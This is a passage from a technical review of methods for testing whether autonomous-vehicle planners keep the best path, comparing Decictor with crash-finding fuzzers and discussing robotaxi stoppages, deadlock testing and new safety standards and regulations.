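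If a safety tool leaves the planner no safe path, the resulting crash can't be used to judge the planner. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 192 crashes produced by AVFuzzer, which attributed 151 to the other vehicles. For DriveFuzz, the figure was 10 of 31. Safety tools therefore also produce false alarms, though for a different reason from Decictor's. They produce duplicates too, such as 52 crashes found by DoppelTest that came from only four distinct situations.

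### Seven crash-finding tools with a path check

Cheng and colleagues tested whether crash-finding tools also produce non-optimal decision scenarios. They gave each of seven tools four hours per seed and applied Decictor's consistency check to the resulting drives. The table shows the average totals for the six seeds. "Confirmed" means all reviewers judged the new path worse, and "valid" means the ego vehicle could still drive its old path.

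| Tool | Scenes flagged | Scenes confirmed | Valid changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BehAVExplor | 17.2 | 8.4 | 32.0% |
| SAMOTA | 16.4 | 9.4 | 56.1% |
| DriveFuzz | 15.6 | 5.2 | 38.5% |
| DeepCollision | 15.3 | 4.8 | 55.5% |
| AVFuzzer | 9.7 | 3.3 | 41.2% |
| scenoRITA | 9.0 | 3.6 | 95.5% |
| DoppelTest | 1.8 | 0.6 | 93.8% |
| Random search | 16.7 | 9.5 | 70.8% |

Only BehAVExplor flagged more scenes than plain random search, and none of the seven had more scenes confirmed. Decictor flagged 63.9.

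Some of the tools look better per scene than per hour. SAMOTA flagged about 1 scene in 54 and BehAVExplor about 1 in 64, compared with 1 in 75 for random search. But SAMOTA spends about 32 seconds per scene training a model to predict test results, so it tested roughly 146 scenes in four hours, while random search tested 209.

Cheng and colleagues attribute BehAVExplor's result to its preference for varied behaviour, which makes it more likely to find a changed path. DoppelTest and scenoRITA both make many of their changes too far from the ego vehicle to affect it, but scenoRITA adds more obstacles, which may explain why it flagged more scenes than DoppelTest.

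None of the seven tools flagged anything in the lane-following seed. Cheng and colleagues explain that the tools do not consider how static obstacles affect the car, which cause most of the failures in that seed. This explanation is only partial, because random search did add static obstacles and still flagged just 0.2 scenes there. It flagged 4.4 when it also had to keep new objects out of the old path. A cone seems to reveal the planner's weakness only if it stands close to the path without blocking it.

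The review also removed a larger share of most tools' scenes. Reviewers confirmed 57% of the scenes from SAMOTA and from random search, but only 31% to 40% for five of the other tools. In many of the rejected scenes, the change probably blocked the planner's path, which gave the planner a good reason to leave it. This can't explain scenoRITA's rejected scenes, because almost all of that tool's changes left the path clear. The choice of seed also matters. The sixth seed produced 5.0 of AVFuzzer's 9.7 flagged scenes, and reviewers confirmed only 0.6 of those 5.0.

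### How fair the comparison is

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may not be entirely fair. All seven tools search for dangerous situations, and when they succeed, the run ends in a crash, which doesn't count here. A low score therefore doesn't mean that DoppelTest is bad at finding crashes.

Cheng and colleagues also had to move five of the tools to a different simulator. AVFuzzer, BehAVExplor and DeepCollision used LGSVL, which its developer has discontinued. SAMOTA and DriveFuzz used CARLA with other driving systems. They say they changed mainly the code that connects each tool to the simulator and kept the search methods the same. But a search method that suits one simulator may need different settings in another. Cheng and colleagues also gave every tool the same driving task as Decictor and doubled the length of scenoRITA's and DoppelTest's simulations so that the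 ego vehicle had time to finish.

The random search that used Decictor's own changes is a fairer comparison than the seven tools, and it flagged 35.4 scenes. The results for the seven tools support the narrower claim that a company that tests only for crashes will produce few scenes where the planner fails to keep the best path, and will not notice the ones it does produce.

Adding a path check to existing safety tests would add little running time. Decictor's checks take about 1.6 seconds per scene, compared with 67 seconds for the simulation. Because crash-finding tools often block the old path, testers would also have to replay that path in each flagged scene. For BehAVExplor's 17.2 flagged scenes, the replays would take about 20 minutes after 24 hours of searching. The added check would find some poor paths, but far fewer than a search designed to find them.

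### Whether a poor path is a safety problem

According to Li and colleagues, a planner in a difficult situation can choose an unsafe way to drive, a safe but poor one, or one that is both safe and good. Path-keeping tests are meant to detect safe but poor driving, which collision tests miss. A car can often pass a collision test by not moving, and a car that always gives way at an empty junction would pass while annoying its passengers and holding up traffic.

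Cheng and colleagues class the choice of path as a non-safety-critical requirement, but they argue that poor choices can add to the danger. With the two cones at the junction, they say the worse path from the adjacent lane would raise the risk in real traffic. Each extra lane change brings the car close to vehicles it would not otherwise have met.

A sudden stop can be more dangerous. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and brakes hard for a harmless object. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes equally hard. To avoid a crash, that driver needs a gap of at least

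15 × 1.5 = 22.5 metres

With a gap of 15 metres, the second car hits the first. Decictor would discard this run because it ended in a collision. A safety test may also leave it out, because testers often try to exclude crashes caused by other drivers. Parashar and Fan, for example, treat a crash as irrelevant to testing the automated car's driving policy if a negligent driver runs into the back of the car. A needless stop could therefore contribute to a crash without either type of test reporting it.

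A planner may also have good reason to leave the best path. Planners act on forecasts, so a path that proves best in hindsight may have looked risky at the time. Cones often mark roadworks, where a worker might step into the lane. Suppose a detour adds ten seconds, and a developer treats hitting a worker as being as bad as a delay of 100,000 seconds. The detour is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of hitting a worker by more than 1 in 10,000.

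This calculation has to include the risk of the detour. If changing lanes raises the probability of another serious collision by 1 in 10,000, that added risk cancels the benefit. Slowing down is often a better precaution, because it gives the car more time to react without moving it into other traffic. Decictor's check accepts a slower drive along the old path, so it doesn't penalise this form of caution.

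### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

The most prominent case of robotaxis stopping needlessly occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and knocked out its traffic lights. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic, and raises the prospect of hundreds of stopped robotaxis getting in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

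Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, but sometimes requested a confirmation check first. So many requests came at once that they backed up, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. It has since begun giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively.

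The long waits were over-cautious, but according to Waymo they were caused by the confirmation procedure, not the choice of path. A simulation of one car at one dark traffic light would probably not have revealed the problem, because the backlog arose only when many cars sent help requests at the same time.

In another large stoppage, more than 100 cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, halted in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. The news agency AP reported that some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic, though nobody was hurt. Police blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating, and the cause was still under investigation the next day, according to Reuters (2026). The service uses a commercial version of the software that Cheng and colleagues tested, but that doesn't show that the faults they found caused the stoppage. Because so many cars stopped on the same evening, a shared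 failure seems more likely than many separate planning mistakes.

Crash statistics do not measure such disruption, because a car can block a fire engine without hitting anything. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation which found that robotaxis had disrupted emergency responses and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's own data, meanwhile, show that its cars are much less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries.

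These cases show that needless stops can cause harm on public roads. To show that a planner gave up a good path because of a harmless object, investigators would still have to replay its decision with the object removed.

### Testing that the planner reacts when it should

Robotaxis have also failed in the opposite way, by keeping to their path when they should have changed it. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026).

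The problem returned in November, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). Waymo said the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five US areas where its cars had driven on them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

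A car can enter a construction site because it fails to detect the cones, its map is out of date, or its planner gives the cones too little weight. Whatever the cause, Waymo's case shows why developers can't fix a planner's excessive caution by teaching it to ignore cones.

Decictor's test alone would report no failures for a program that simply repeated the seed drive, because every run would either keep the old path or end in a failed task, which Decictor discards. Similarly, a planner that never stopped would satisfy PlanFuzz's rule for following a lane.

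Li and colleagues argue that a valid test has to force the car to change its behaviour, because otherwise a reckless car can pass by luck. They give the example of a car merging into a main road. Let *x*ₑ and *v*ₑ be the ego vehicle's distance from the merge point and its speed, and let *x*ₐ and *v*ₐ be the same for a car on the main road. If neither changes speed, they can collide within *d* metres of the merge point only if

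|*x*ₑ/*v*ₑ − *x*ₐ/*v*ₐ| ≤ *d*/*v*ₑ + *d*/*v*ₐ

If both drive at the same speed and *d* is 5 metres, their starting distances must differ by no more than 10 metres. In any other scene, an ego vehicle that ignores the main road still merges safely.

By this standard, a path-keeping test is incomplete, since the correct response is to carry on as before. The remedy is to pair each harmless change with a similar one that matters. Suppose a lane is 3.5 metres wide, the car is 2.1 metres wide, and a cone reaches *e* metres into the lane from one side:

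- If *e* is at most 0.8 metres, the car fits with at least 0.3 metres to spare on each side, and it should normally keep its lane.
- If *e* is between 0.8 and 1.4 metres, the car fits, but the right decision depends on its speed and on how much room a careful driver would want.
- If *e* is more than 1.4 metres, the car doesn't fit, and it has to leave the lane or stop.

A tester could run the scene with the cone at 0.1 metres and again at 1.6 metres. The planner would pass only if it keeps the lane in the first run and avoids the cone in the second. Decictor's replay could check both scenes, because the old path should still work in the first and fail in the second.

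The grid check would not work for the second run. A car that steers round the cone and returns to its lane may share most of its cells with the seed drive, so it would count as having kept its path. The tester should instead check that the car avoided the cone and then completed its task, or stopped safely if no other path was open. This is an ordinary safety test, so safety tools could supply many of the scenes.

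Tests for collisions and rule violations would not supply changes that make another path better without blocking the old one. If a slow lorry pulls out ahead and the next lane is empty, a planner that stays behind the lorry for ten minutes causes no crash. The tester again needs human judgement about which path is best in such cases.

Li and colleagues call a driving system "rational" if, whenever it passes a difficult test, it also passes easier versions of that test. Most of the eight open systems they tested were not rational. A planner that responds correctly with the cone at 0.1 and 1.6 metres may therefore still make a mistake at 0.5 metres, so testers should try several positions between the extremes.

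Researchers should also report unnecessary path changes separately from failures to react. If one planner leaves its path in 2 of 100 harmless scenes but fails to react in 10 of 100 blocked ones, and another does the reverse, both make 12 mistakes, but the first is far more dangerous. Fail2Drive's pairs of routes already include both harmless changes and blocked roads, so researchers could report its results this way.

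Li and colleagues limit their framework to normal operating conditions, which they define as excluding temporary construction sites. This keeps the tests fair to the software but leaves out the conditions that led to Waymo's recall. As Waymo has expanded, its cars have kept meeting situations they are not prepared to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

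### Tests for deadlock and discomfort

Some researchers test for other poor driving that need not end in a crash, such as deadlock, in which several cars wait for each other indefinitely. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang et al., 2025) describes two automated cars at a junction, one going straight on and the other turning left. Each stops to let the other go first, which would be sensible if only one car did it, but because both do, neither moves.

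STCLocker detects a deadlock by recording which car is waiting for which. It counts car *i* as waiting for car *j* if *i* has stopped and the path it was about to take conflicts with the predicted path of *j*. It then looks for a closed loop, such as

*i* → *j* → *k* → *i*

This oracle doesn't require knowing the best path, because a loop in which no car can move is clearly a failure. To produce such loops, STCLocker changes the cars' routes and starting times so they reach the same stretch of road at the same time. In tests of two driving systems in CARLA, STCLocker found 188.2 deadlock scenarios, compared with 58.8 for the best alternative method.

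Deadlock is a practical concern for large fleets. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis during the San Francisco power cut. Clearing such a jam might require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent. Decictor's test has the same limitation because the driving software controls only one car and all the others follow scripts.

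scenoRITA also measures comfort, counting hard braking and rapid acceleration as failures alongside collisions and speeding. Decictor misses this behaviour when the car stays on its old path. But a limit on braking can't distinguish a needless stop from a necessary one, because both may feel the same to a passenger. A tester could compare braking in the seed scene with braking after a harmless cone is added, and any large increase would need an explanation.

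Comfort can also conflict with safety. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, Apollo's path optimiser, which favours a smooth ride, kept the car from braking as hard as it could, and the car hit a stationary vehicle.

### What the industry considers important

Developers currently give crashes priority. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at a long-established car company for *From Research to Practice*. The practitioners proposed 12 open questions about testing, and five of the practitioners rated each question for importance and urgency. The two highest-rated questions, with 4.4 out of 5 each, were how to test end-to-end systems and how to show that the tests are complete.

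The researchers screened 1,389 papers and chose 17 for the practitioners to assess. Sixteen of these describe ways to generate critical scenes. The practitioners thought STCLocker's deadlocks were less critical than collisions and not a current priority, but that the method might become more relevant for large numbers of automated vehicles.

The review did not cover Decictor, because its search included only end-to-end systems and Decictor was tested on a modular one. Decictor's absence from the 17 papers doesn't mean that the practitioners rejected path-keeping tests. The views of one company's staff may also differ from those of a robotaxi operator whose cars have blocked a city's streets.

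The practitioners hesitated to use other tools because they doubted that generated scenes were realistic and found methods with many stages hard to fit into their existing systems. Both concerns would apply to Decictor too. A path-keeping test requires engineers to add objects to a scene and let the car drive through it again, but many of the company's test scenes are recordings of real drives, which engineers can't always search or alter freely.

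They were more positive about comparing versions of the same software. They said that CoCoMagic, Yousefizadeh and colleagues' tool for finding differences between versions, suited their regression testing, which checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. Path-keeping tests would also suit regression testing. A company could keep a set of approved seeds and harmless changes, run them after every update, and investigate any scene in which only the new version leaves its path.

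### Standards and regulation

International standards on testing automated vehicles mainly concern safety. ISO 34502, published in 2022, sets out a framework for evaluating safety using scenarios. Kim and colleagues used it to describe how another vehicle can move relative to the ego vehicle. They combined eight positions with nine manoeuvres, such as cutting in while braking, and kept the 32 combinations that might interfere with the ego vehicle. Some of the 40 they left out, such as a vehicle behind that slows down, would be useful in a path-keeping test because they should not change which path is best.

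ISO 21448, also published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken down, for example because the designers overlooked a situation. Li and colleagues mention its predecessor, ISO/PAS 21448, among the standards intended to make safety assessments more valid. ISO 21448 could apply to a planner that brakes sharply for a harmless cone if the braking creates an unreasonable risk, but it would not apply to a detour that only wastes a minute.

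A United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

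The forum adopted a regulation for approving vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, and a parallel Global Technical Regulation developed by China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan. China is also preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements for highly automated cars, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

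According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Global Technical Regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system and test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They must also present a safety case, a documented argument that the system can perform the whole driving task safely. Path-keeping tests could add to the simulation evidence, particularly where a needless stop or lane change would endanger other people.

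The regulation also provides for monitoring and reporting once the cars are on the road. If those reports include needless stops and detours as well as crashes, they could show how often such failures happen in traffic, which simulations like Decictor's cannot show.
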